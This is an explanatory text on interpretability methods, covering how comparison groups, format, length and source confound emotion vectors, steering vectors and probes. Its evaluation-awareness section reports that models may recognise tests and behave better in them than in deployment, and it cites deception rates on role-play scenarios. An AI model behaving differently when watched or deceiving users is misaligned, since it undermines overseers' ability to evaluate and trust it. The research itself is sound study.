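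| | Wikipedia | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| | General web pages | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |

For toxic text, an overlap of 0.07 means the two circuits shared only 4 of their 30 connections. The steering vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.60, whereas unrelated directions in a space this large would be close to 0. Different features can point in similar directions, so their average changes less than the list of features does. Changing the comparison group would therefore undermine a claim that particular features make up the toxicity circuit, but not a claim that a direction reduces toxicity.

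The sycophancy result disappeared when the comparison group was ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia articles. The target prompts are all multiple-choice questions, so the connections that best separate them from the articles probably respond to the format. Suppose a format connection appears in 95% of the target prompts and 2% of the articles, while a sycophancy connection appears in 60% and 5%. The format connection scores 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 and the sycophancy connection 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55, so with enough format connections, none of the 30 places go to sycophancy connections. If the comparison prompts are also multiple-choice questions, the format connection might score 0.95 − 0.95 = 0 and the sycophancy connection 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

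Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the failure to this mismatch, but matching the format alone did not make the result reliable. When they drew new comparison prompts from the same source, the reduction fell from 0.070 to 0.014, below the 0.02 they treat as meaningful elsewhere in the paper. When they redrew both the target and comparison prompts, the reduction averaged 0.073 over two draws. A researcher should therefore repeat the analysis with several comparison groups of the same kind before trying different kinds.

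### A reference for 171 emotions

When studying many related properties, researchers can compare each group of inputs with all the others. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026) to look for directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers had the model write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. Every emotion has the same topics, so the average effect of topic cancels when emotions are compared. The researchers averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion might not be apparent before then, and took most of their results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

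If m₁ to m₁₇₁ are the average activations for the emotions, the vector for emotion e is

vₑ = mₑ − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₇₁) / 171.

Subtracting the mean over all emotions removes what the stories share, such as being fiction and having a character with strong feelings. Subtracting the average of a neutral group would leave the strong feelings in. Suppose the first number in an activation measures how emotional a text is and the second measures how pleasant the emotion is. Happy stories average (3, 2), sad ones (3, −2) and neutral ones (0, 0). After subtracting the neutral average, the happy and sad vectors are (3, 2) and (3, −2), with a cosine similarity of 0.38. After subtracting the mean of the two emotions, they are (0, 2) and (0, −2), with a cosine similarity of −1. So happiness and sadness can look related or opposite depending on which average is subtracted. The neutral average is more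 useful for studying whether a text is emotional, and the mean over emotions for studying which emotion it expresses.

Subtracting the mean from a set of emotion vectors makes them add up to zero, so at least some pairs must point in opposing directions. The informative result is which pairs do, and in Claude they included joy and sadness. The comparison also depends on which emotions are on the list. If most of them are unpleasant, the mean is unpleasant too, and a neutral emotion will look mildly pleasant. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used human ratings of the words and found that this list does lean towards the negative.

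Changing the reference doesn't affect how the emotion vectors differ from one another, because the same vector is subtracted from each. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotions differed mainly in valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports the same two dimensions in three other models, using neutral text as the reference instead. This supports the finding in more models, but it isn't evidence that the choice of reference is unimportant.

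Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that properties unrelated to emotion could still influence the activation along their vectors. To reduce this, they ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They took enough components to explain 50% of the variance and removed them from each emotion vector:

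v′ = v − (v·p₁)p₁ − (v·p₂)p₂ − …

Each p is a component of length 1. For example, if v is (3, 4) and neutral text varies along the first axis, then p₁ is (1, 0) and the cleaned vector is (0, 4).

This step assumes that whatever varies within neutral text has nothing to do with emotion. It also can't remove a confound that neutral text lacks. For example, characters in the sad stories may often cry, but neutral transcripts will hardly vary in how much crying they contain, so a direction for crying would stay in the vector. The cleaning made the token-by-token readings less noisy, but the main findings held without it.

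### Checks on the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues write that their vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds". They ran several checks to find out how serious the confounds were.

They computed the vectors' activations on a large collection of other documents, including web text and conversations with chatbots. The passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated that vector's emotion. The vectors therefore probably don't respond only to something peculiar to the stories, although the strongest examples reveal little about more typical passages.

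Next, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. The message for "happy" mentions a daughter's first steps, and the one for "desperate" mentions an eviction notice after 18 months without work. They measured the activations at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the model's reply. The vector for the suggested emotion was generally strongly active, so the vectors can't depend only on emotion words. The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, including one about a colleague stealing credit. They attribute this to the model preparing an empathetic reply. A vector measured at that position may therefore reflect the upcoming reply more than the user's mood.

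The messages still differ in vocabulary, so the researchers also used templates in which only a quantity changes. In one, a user reports feeling great after taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams changes one digit. Early layers showed no clear difference at that digit, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose. The response must depend on what the number means in context, since 8 is not frightening in itself.

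This check is the strongest of the three against confounds in wording, but it leaves a rival explanation. A dangerous dose is also frightening, so the vector might track danger rather than fear. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) raises this question in its title. Inputs in which a character is calm in real danger, or terrified of something harmless, would separate the two.

The researchers also built vectors from dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions were chosen independently. When they averaged over a speaker's own turns, the vectors for that speaker's emotions agreed fairly well with the ones from stories. Across the 12 messages, one set explained on average 66% of the variance in the other. Averaging over the other speaker's turns gave vectors for the same emotions that were nearly perpendicular to the own-turn vectors. The choice of tokens to average can therefore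 matter as much as the choice of texts.

Researchers trained a probe on five kinds of dialogue to detect a character's lasting emotional state, including emotions the character hides. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. On natural documents, its activations were very low, and even the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe might have learned quirks of the training dialogues that the held-out dialogues shared.

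Steering provided evidence that the model uses the story-based vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to score each activity with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. These results show that the vectors affect behaviour, but a vector that mixes an emotion with a confound could affect it too.

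### How much comes from the words alone

Hollowell repeated the first part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, a model without chatbot training. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 following the same design. Hollowell checked a sample of 300 by hand and found that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and none used the emotion word.

The main pattern reappeared. The emotion vectors differed most along a direction that correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second direction correlated with arousal ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.66 in Claude, but only in later layers and with the full list of emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. The number of groups can therefore determine whether a dimension appears.

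Hollowell also ran the whole procedure on the starting vectors of the tokens, before any layer had processed them. This amounts to averaging the words of each story without regard to their order or context:

| Measure | Starting vectors | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human ratings of arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |

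Much of the pattern was already present in the starting vectors. Stories about different emotions use different words, even when they avoid naming the emotion, and words with related meanings have similar starting vectors. Finding that "afraid" lies close to "scared" in a later layer is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the meaning of the stories. The increase in the match with arousal is better evidence, because the layers must have produced it. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected a simple word-based model to show similar structure, and treated the arrangement of the emotions as a sanity check. Any researcher with grouped texts can run this baseline with little compute.

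The replication also raises doubts about judging a vector by its strongest activations. In 25 million tokens of other text, 90 of the 171 vectors (53%) peaked on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the", compared with 66% of random directions. Of those 90, 36 peaked on a digit in placeholders like "NAME_1", which replace people's names in one of the data sets. The passages around the peaks usually fitted the emotion, but most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" did not, and both sets included a patent for a combustion engine. A vector's single highest token can therefore be weak evidence of what the vector represents, even when the vector picks out emotional passages.

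### When a model writes the stimuli

Most researchers couldn't collect 205,200 human-written stories with controlled topics and emotions, so they have a language model write them. Sofroniew and colleagues also saw an advantage in using the model under study, because its stories would contain what it associates with each emotion.

The disadvantage is that the model's writing habits get mixed in with the property. If it tends to write about tea and rain to convey calm, the "calm" vector will partly represent tea and rain. Subtracting the mean over emotions doesn't help, because the habit is specific to one emotion. A test that relies on the same stereotype can miss the problem. In Anthropic's study, the test message for "calm" describes someone with a cup of tea watching the rain.

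If a model writes one group and people write the other, authorship differs between the groups along with the target property, so a component that responds to machine-written text will seem to represent the property. The same author, or the same mix of authors, should write every group.

To separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the reader, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, had two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write 9 stories for each of the 171 emotions. Both models then read both sets. The table shows the highest correlation with human ratings in any layer:

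| Model reading | Model that wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence appeared whichever model wrote the stories. Arousal was at least about twice as clear in Gemma's stories as in Apertus's when either model read them. Apertus did worse on its own stories, so models don't simply recognise emotion best in their own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of arousal, though they have not tested this. A researcher with only the Apertus stories might have concluded that neither model represents arousal.

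In Hollowell's replication, Claude wrote the stories and Gemma read them, so the valence result doesn't require a model to read its own writing. But no version of the study built its vectors from human-written stories, so writing habits that language models share could still affect all the vectors. To guard against this, a researcher can have two or more models write texts for every combination of topic and property, compute the direction separately for each writer, and keep a smaller human-written set for testing. Someone who doesn't know the intended labels should also read a sample, because a model asked for a subtle emotion may write an obvious one.

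## Separating the target property from format, length and topic

Groups of texts usually differ in more than the target property. Benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, have a fixed layout, while users' messages tend to be short and informal. A researcher who compares the two is also comparing layouts, lengths and topics. The table lists four remedies, from most to least reliable:

| Remedy | What the researcher does | Cost | What stays uncontrolled |
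|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Collects texts for every combination of the properties | Each extra yes-or-no property doubles the number of combinations, and some are rare | Properties left out of the design |
| Matching | Selects texts so that both groups have, for example, the same spread of lengths | Many texts go to waste, and those that remain may be unusual | Every property except the matched ones |
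| Rewriting | Gives the texts in one group the format of the other | Someone has to check the rewrites | Changes in content, and the rewriter's own habits |
| Projection | Removes the confound's direction from the finished vector | Requires a good estimate of that direction | Confounds whose direction is unknown |

Researchers often combine these remedies. Rewriting, for example, can supply combinations that rarely occur naturally.

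### Every combination of two properties

The factorial designs that brain-imaging researchers adopted also work for texts. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a component represents sarcasm, and has texts in two formats. With invented average activations:

| | Sarcastic | Sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 7 | 4 |
| Emails | 5 | 2 |

Sarcasm raises the activation by 3 in both formats, and reviews score 2 higher than emails whether or not they are sarcastic. A researcher who had only sarcastic reviews and sincere emails would see a difference of 7 − 2 = 5 and could not tell how much of it came from the format. Comparing all four cells also shows whether the effect of sarcasm depends on the format. If sarcastic emails had averaged 2, the same as sincere emails, the researcher would know that the component responds to sarcasm only in reviews.

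The cells don't need equal numbers of texts, as long as the researcher averages each cell separately before comparing them. But each yes-or-no property doubles the number of cells, so three properties make 8 cells and ten make 1,024. A researcher can cross the one or two most likely confounds and match the groups on the others.

### What the 2025 probes seemed to show

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, shows why crossing matters. A model that can recognise tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use (deployment).

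Asking a model whether it is in a test may itself suggest a test, so *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked at activations instead. The main probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was built from about 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" They gave the model each question with the answers "yes" and "no" in turn and took the difference between the mean activations, so the answer itself is a possible confound.

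They then scored prompts from tests and from ordinary use. The probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length, 0.598 for one that counted special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They concluded that the probe had learned "meaningful evaluation awareness features" rather than just spurious correlations. The probe also classified most prompts from three of four deception tests as test-like, including 80.6% of a set of role-playing scenarios, which suggested that models represent such tests as artificial.

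These baselines make it unlikely that the probe measured only length or only punctuation. They don't rule out that it measured layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that the probe misclassified some users' maths questions as tests. A probe that detects benchmark format would make the same errors.

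### Crossing context with format

In March 2026, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether probes of this general kind track context or format. Context here means whether a prompt is for testing a model or for getting help from it. The design has four cells:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Messages from ShareGPT, rewritten as benchmark questions |
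| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a data set of dialogues for testing reasoning | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT |

Many studies train a probe on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages (the top-left and bottom-right cells). There, evaluation always comes with benchmark format, so the probe could be detecting either one. Context and format predict opposite results in the other two cells, which contain evaluations written like ordinary messages and real user requests written like benchmark questions.

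Devbunova first matched the lengths of the two ordinary groups. The median benchmark question had 248 characters, and the median ShareGPT message had 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew as many ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions from each range. This gave 1,076 prompts per group, with nearly the same spread of lengths.

The matched messages are longer than most messages people send, so results from them may not apply to typical ones. Matching on length can also select unusual examples of the target property if that property affects length. For example, if polite requests are usually longer than blunt ones, matching leaves terse polite requests and wordy blunt ones.

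Devbunova filled the cell for deployment in benchmark format by having a language model, DeepSeek-V3, sort the ShareGPT messages by the benchmark they most resembled and rewrite them in that benchmark's style. A question about removing a wine stain might become a multiple-choice question with four cleaning methods. The cell excludes messages that suited none of the three benchmarks, so it probably covers a narrower range of topics than the original messages.

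Some rewrites mistakenly contained answers, for example in an "Answer:" line that the rewriting model had filled in. The ordinary probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before Devbunova removed these answers and 94–95% afterwards. The leaked answers hid part of the effect of format, probably because they made the rewrites look less like real benchmark questions, which don't include answers. The probe also read the activation at the last token, where a leaked answer would often be. In another data set, leakage could just as easily exaggerate an effect, so a researcher should search every rewrite for added material before looking at the results.

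Devbunova then compared the ordinary probe with one trained on all four cells, both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24:

| Cell | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
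| Deployment, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ordinary probe followed the format almost perfectly, so it was right only when format and context agreed. Results were similar at every layer reported. Devbunova also rewrote the ShareGPT messages in a formal, impersonal style without changing their layout. The ordinary probe classified about 0% of these as evaluations, so it was responding to layout rather than tone.

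This shows that the usual training data can't provide evidence of evaluation awareness. It doesn't show that models lack it, as Devbunova points out.

### How far the result reaches

Devbunova tested a single model with 8 billion parameters, but reliance on format may depend on model size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts as evaluation or deployment and explain why. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons. Near 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and the models more often mentioned recognising a benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. A model's stated reasons may not match its computation, but a separate measurement of how much each token influenced the classification was consistent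 with this shift. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total influence in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium.

Devbunova also didn't retest Nguyen and colleagues' probe, which was built from yes-or-no questions rather than benchmarks and chats. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) later built probes the same way for ten Gemma models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. At each model's best layer, the AUROC averaged 0.73 on prompts from the data set Nguyen and colleagues used and 0.70 on Devbunova's prompts, so controlling the format made little difference to these probes.

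However, both scores depend on using the test prompts to pick the best of 25 to 47 layers. The AUROC averaged over all layers was 0.51 on both sets, close to chance. Nguyen and colleagues had also chosen their layer by its score on the test prompts. A researcher who searches many layers should choose one using separate data and report its score on the test set.

Nayan and colleagues also asked models directly whether prompts came from an evaluation. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary conversations to 0.508 on Devbunova's prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. They attribute the drop to reliance on format. The MuTual cell could also explain part of it, because a model that finds no sign of a test in the opening line of a dialogue gets that prompt wrong.

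### Context or source

The probe trained on all four cells may appear successful because it learned to recognise where the texts came from. Devbunova trained it on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the other 20%, which came from the same sources. Only the two deployment cells began as ShareGPT messages, so ShareGPT origin is aliased with deployment across the whole design, even though format is not aliased with context.

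The MuTual cell is the weakest part. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue and describes the result as an approximation of casual evaluation. Without the rest of the dialogue and the question about it, the line doesn't test anything. The probe classified all of these lines as evaluations, but they contain little from which a model could infer that it was being tested. Something else the lines have in common is a more plausible explanation for the perfect score.

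Length may also have helped the probe, since Devbunova matched it only between the two ordinary groups. The evaluation prompts tend to be shorter in both formats. The MuTual lines are shorter than the ShareGPT messages, and the benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewrites. That slight difference is too small to explain the probe's accuracy on the benchmark-format prompts, but the probe could have used length as one clue among several.

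A prompt's source data set is easy to recognise from a model's activations. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 data sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same data sets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out whole data sets for testing. Another classifier identified a prompt's data set with 89% accuracy from raw activations and 96.6% from sparse autoencoder features. Eleven of the data sets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label those prompts correctly by recognising their data set.

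Nayan and colleagues provide a closer look at Devbunova's prompts. They measured the average activation of several sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, including these two:

| Prompts | Feature 547 | Feature 15800 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 1.6 | 12.3 |
| Evaluation, casual format | 44.6 | 0.04 |
| Deployment, benchmark format | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Deployment, casual format | 13.8 | 1.0 |
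| Deployment, casual format, formal tone | 46.6 | 1.1 |

The separate cells suggest that the two features are not both evaluation features. A researcher who compared only averages might miss this, because both features are more active on average for evaluation prompts than for deployment prompts. Feature 547 is active mainly on casual prompts. Among these, it is more active on the MuTual lines than on the ShareGPT messages, but making the messages more formal raises its activation to about the same level. Its response therefore depends on format and tone, and can be explained without context.

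Feature 15800 is active almost only on the original benchmark questions. It barely responds to rewrites in the same format or to the MuTual lines, so neither format nor evaluation in general explains its activity. It may respond to the benchmarks' typical wording, and a probe could use such a feature to recognise the source. These measurements come from a different, smaller model, so they don't show what Devbunova's probe used.

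Devbunova did test both probes on 920 prompts from new sources, the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, which consist of harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluations. The prompts are free-form and were written to test models, so under the study's own definitions they arguably belong in the same cell as the MuTual lines. The probe trained on all four cells therefore went from 100% correct on a familiar source to 0% on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise sources. But harmful requests also resemble what real users might ask, so the model may not represent them as tests.

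A researcher could help settle this by adding a cell of MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions rewritten as casual requests, for instance from someone who is stuck on a problem. If the probe had learned to recognise MuTual, it should fail on these. Even if it succeeded, it could be recognising exam topics, because the questions would still come from benchmarks.

The researcher should therefore also hold out entire sources in every cell. The probe could be trained on ShareGPT and tested on WildChat, another collection of users' conversations, both in its original form and rewritten as benchmark questions. If the probe tracks context, the percentages it classifies as evaluations should be close to those for ShareGPT, which were 0% and 7.2%. If it relies on features specific to ShareGPT, it should make many more errors. For the evaluation cells, the researcher would test on benchmarks that were not in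 the probe's training data.

A stricter test would keep the source, format and topic identical by using the same text and changing only its stated purpose. One version of a prompt could say that an examiner will grade the answer, and the other that a customer will use it. The claim would be narrower, covering only tests that the prompt announces.

### What a rewrite can change

Rewriting test prompts as casual requests is laborious, and the results may differ from the originals in more than format. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote 371 role-playing scenarios designed to tempt a model to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven casual versions of each, and the researchers kept the one that the probe from Nguyen and colleagues scored as most like deployment, then checked all 371 by hand. Yet the share of prompts that passed the probe's threshold for deployment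 rose only from 14.8% to 26.4%. The average length of the scenarios also fell by 6.4%.

The six models tested gave deceptive answers to the rewritten prompts 25.5 percentage points less often on average, and refused 12.8 points more often. Xiong and colleagues interpret this as evidence of evaluation awareness, but their own example suggests that the change in task could explain it. In the original, the model plays an employee who wants to damage a co-worker's reputation, and a colleague asks whether a rumour about that co-worker is true. In the rewrite, a user asks the model what to say to make the co-worker look bad. A model could refuse this direct request for help with harming someone more often than the role-play without detecting whether it is being tested.

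Choosing rewrites by their probe score also introduces the probe's confounds into the selection. If the probe partly tracks layout, this method will favour the rewrites with the least layout, whatever else they changed. Someone who can't see the probe scores could choose the rewrites and check that each keeps the original's speaker, request and facts.

A rewrite can also change too little. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and found that its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above on rewritten prompts. The rewrites mostly added text, such as instructions for formatting the answer, before or after both evaluation and deployment prompts, so any difference in layout or source between the two groups remained. The result shows that the probe still works when text is added, but not that it is independent of the original format.

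### Removing a direction afterwards

Sometimes the texts already exist and the researcher can't balance them. It may still be possible to remove a confound from the finished vector, as Anthropic's researchers did for their emotion vectors. If v is the difference of means and u is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the confound, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v·u)u.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how much an unbalanced mix of topics harms steering and how much of that harm correction can undo. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted its instructions into five topics. They built two training sets of the same size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of examples from a single topic. From each set, they computed a steering vector for every concept by subtracting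 the mean over all concepts from that concept's mean.

With the unbalanced set, the uncorrected vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Squaring this shows that topic accounted for about 72% of the vector's squared length. A language model scored the steered text from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently:

| Steering vector | Training set | Score |
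|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Natural mix of topics | 0.565 |
| Uncorrected | About 90% one topic | 0.306 |
| Topic direction removed, using topic labels | About 90% one topic | 0.583 |
| Contrastive projection, without topic labels | About 90% one topic | 0.543 |

The uncorrected vector lost 46% of its score because of the imbalance, and removing the known topic direction restored the full score. Contrastive projection, which Xenos and colleagues propose, kept 88% of the score it had with the natural mix, and its vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic direction.

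Contrastive projection replaces topic labels with a comparison between concepts. For each concept c, the researcher computes a matrix S that describes how far the activations h on its texts spread from the common centre m, which is the mean over all concepts:

S_c = average of (h − m)(h − m)ᵀ over the texts for concept c

A = S_target − r × (average of S over the other concepts).

The number r sets how strongly to penalise directions in which the other concepts also spread. The researcher takes the k leading eigenvectors of A, which are the perpendicular directions with the largest difference between the target's spread and the others', and makes them the columns of a matrix W. The corrected vector is

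v′ = WWᵀv,

which keeps only the part of v that lies in those directions.

Suppose r is 1. If the target concept has a spread of 5 along its own direction and the other concepts have an average spread of 1 along it, that direction scores 5 − 1 = 4. If the target has a spread of 9 along the topic direction and the others average 10, that direction scores 9 − 10 = −1. The method therefore ranks the concept's direction higher, even though the target's texts vary more along the topic direction.

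This works only if the texts for the other concepts also vary along the confound. If only the target's texts came from a website with unusual formatting, the method would keep that formatting as part of the target.

### When the correction removes part of the target

Both corrections can also remove information the researcher wants to keep. Suppose the true vector for formal language is (4, 3) and the direction for legal topics is (0, 1). The two overlap, perhaps because the model represents legal text partly as formal text. Removing the legal direction leaves (4, 0), so the vector loses a real part of formality along with the topic. Contrastive projection can remove what the concepts share, so a vector for anger could lose some of its unpleasantness if the other concepts include fear and disgust.

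A poor estimate of the confound can cause the same kind of loss even when the two true directions are perpendicular. Suppose the target property adds (2, 0) to the activation and a sports topic adds (0, 3). Half the texts have the target property, and 90% of those are about sports, compared with 10% of the rest. By the confounding formula, the uncorrected vector is (2, 0.8 × 3) = (2, 2.4).

The researcher now estimates the sports direction by comparing all the sports texts with all the others. Because 90% of the sports texts have the target property, compared with 10% of the others, the estimate is (0.8 × 2, 3) = (1.6, 3), which includes some of the target direction. Removing this estimate's direction from (2, 2.4) leaves about (0.56, −0.30). The corrected vector is much shorter than the true one and points away from sport. Scaling it up and using it for steering would push the model away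 from sports topics.

The solution is to estimate the sports direction only from texts without the target property. That gives (0, 3), and removing this direction leaves (2, 0), the correct answer. This requires enough exceptions to the usual pattern, in this case sports texts without the property. If every text with the property were about sport and no other text were, the researcher would have no such exceptions. The sports direction estimated from the whole set would then equal the uncorrected vector, and removing it would leave nothing.

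The AxBench experiment was a favourable case for correction because Xenos and colleagues introduced a single confound on purpose and defined the topics by grouping activations, so the topics were bound to be distinct in the model's activation space. Fomin's data sets differed in many ways at once, and the directions that identified a data set partly overlapped with those that separated malicious from harmless prompts. Projection, reweighting the examples and balancing the classes all failed to close the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data sets.

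A small crossed set is enough to check a corrected vector. Within each topic, the vector should still separate texts with the target property from texts without it. Among texts without the property, it should no longer separate the topics.

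## How the source of the texts changes which features appear

To build a balanced set, a researcher has to know which property to test, but often they have only an unlabeled neuron or sparse autoencoder feature. The usual way to label it is to run the model on a large corpus, rank the texts by how strongly they activate the component, and read the top ten or twenty (its "top-activating examples") for something they have in common.

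The list of texts that activate a neuron most strongly can only contain texts from the corpus. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 for questions about songs, 5 for dated events and 4 for scenes in which someone takes an object out of a pocket. Song questions will top the list in a corpus of questions from a website, dated events in an encyclopedia, and pocket scenes in a corpus of novels. Three researchers who each used a different one of these corpora could all find a consistent pattern and still name the neuron differently.

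### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found neurons like this in BERT, a transformer that represents texts as vectors instead of continuing them. They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora and recorded the final layer's vector at a special token that comes before each sentence. The vector has 768 entries, and they treated each entry as a neuron. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 depended on the corpus:

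| Corpus | Sentences searched | What the strongest examples have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set | 58,645 | They describe an event and begin with its date |
| Novels | 198,085 | A character takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

The fourth corpus was a general sample of Wikipedia. To find out how common such patterns are, the researchers collected the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and for 33 random directions, each a random mixture of all the neurons. They added 29 sets of ten randomly drawn sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random:

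| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Top-activating sentences have more in common than random ones. But random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

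The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. The 95% intervals calculated from the study's counts are about 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 5–31% for random sentences. The gap between top-activating and random sentences is therefore clear, but the samples are too small to show that neurons and random directions are exactly alike.

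The annotators may also have seen some patterns that weren't there. At least one annotator found a pattern in 52% of the random sets. The six annotators averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set.

### Why almost any direction gives a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Each corpus occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could separate the four corpora with high accuracy. Within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together. The sentences in a corpus that lie furthest along any direction therefore often come from one cluster and resemble each other, while in another corpus the sentences furthest along the same direction come from a different cluster.

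An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows how this works:

| Cluster | Corpus | Position | Activation along (0.6, 0.8) | Activation along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song questions | Quora | (6, 1) | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Physics questions | Quora | (1, 4) | 3.8 | −1.6 |
| Dated events | Wikipedia | (2, 6) | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Village descriptions | Wikipedia | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1.8 |

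On Quora, questions about songs rank highest along both directions, so a researcher would call both of them song directions. On Wikipedia, the researcher would name the first direction after dated events and the second after villages, although neither direction was chosen to represent any of these topics.

To test this explanation, the researchers compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. If the top sentences come from one cluster, the two sets of distances should be similar. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the average was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically reliable (p = 0.0004), but both values are so low that a single tight cluster can't fully explain the patterns.

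Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top-ten places in that corpus, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted without these outliers.

### Global and dataset-level directions

The study leaves open the possibility that BERT's directions are meaningful, and it distinguishes two kinds. A concept becomes more common along a global direction from any starting point in the space, but along a dataset-level direction only within the region that one corpus occupies. A concept can also be local, which means that its sentences form a cluster but don't become steadily more common along any direction.

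Top-activating examples can't separate these cases, so Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the whole range of activations. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus into five equal groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given token rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, and the frequency rises or falls steadily in only two of them, so a steady trend would appear by chance 1.7% of the time.

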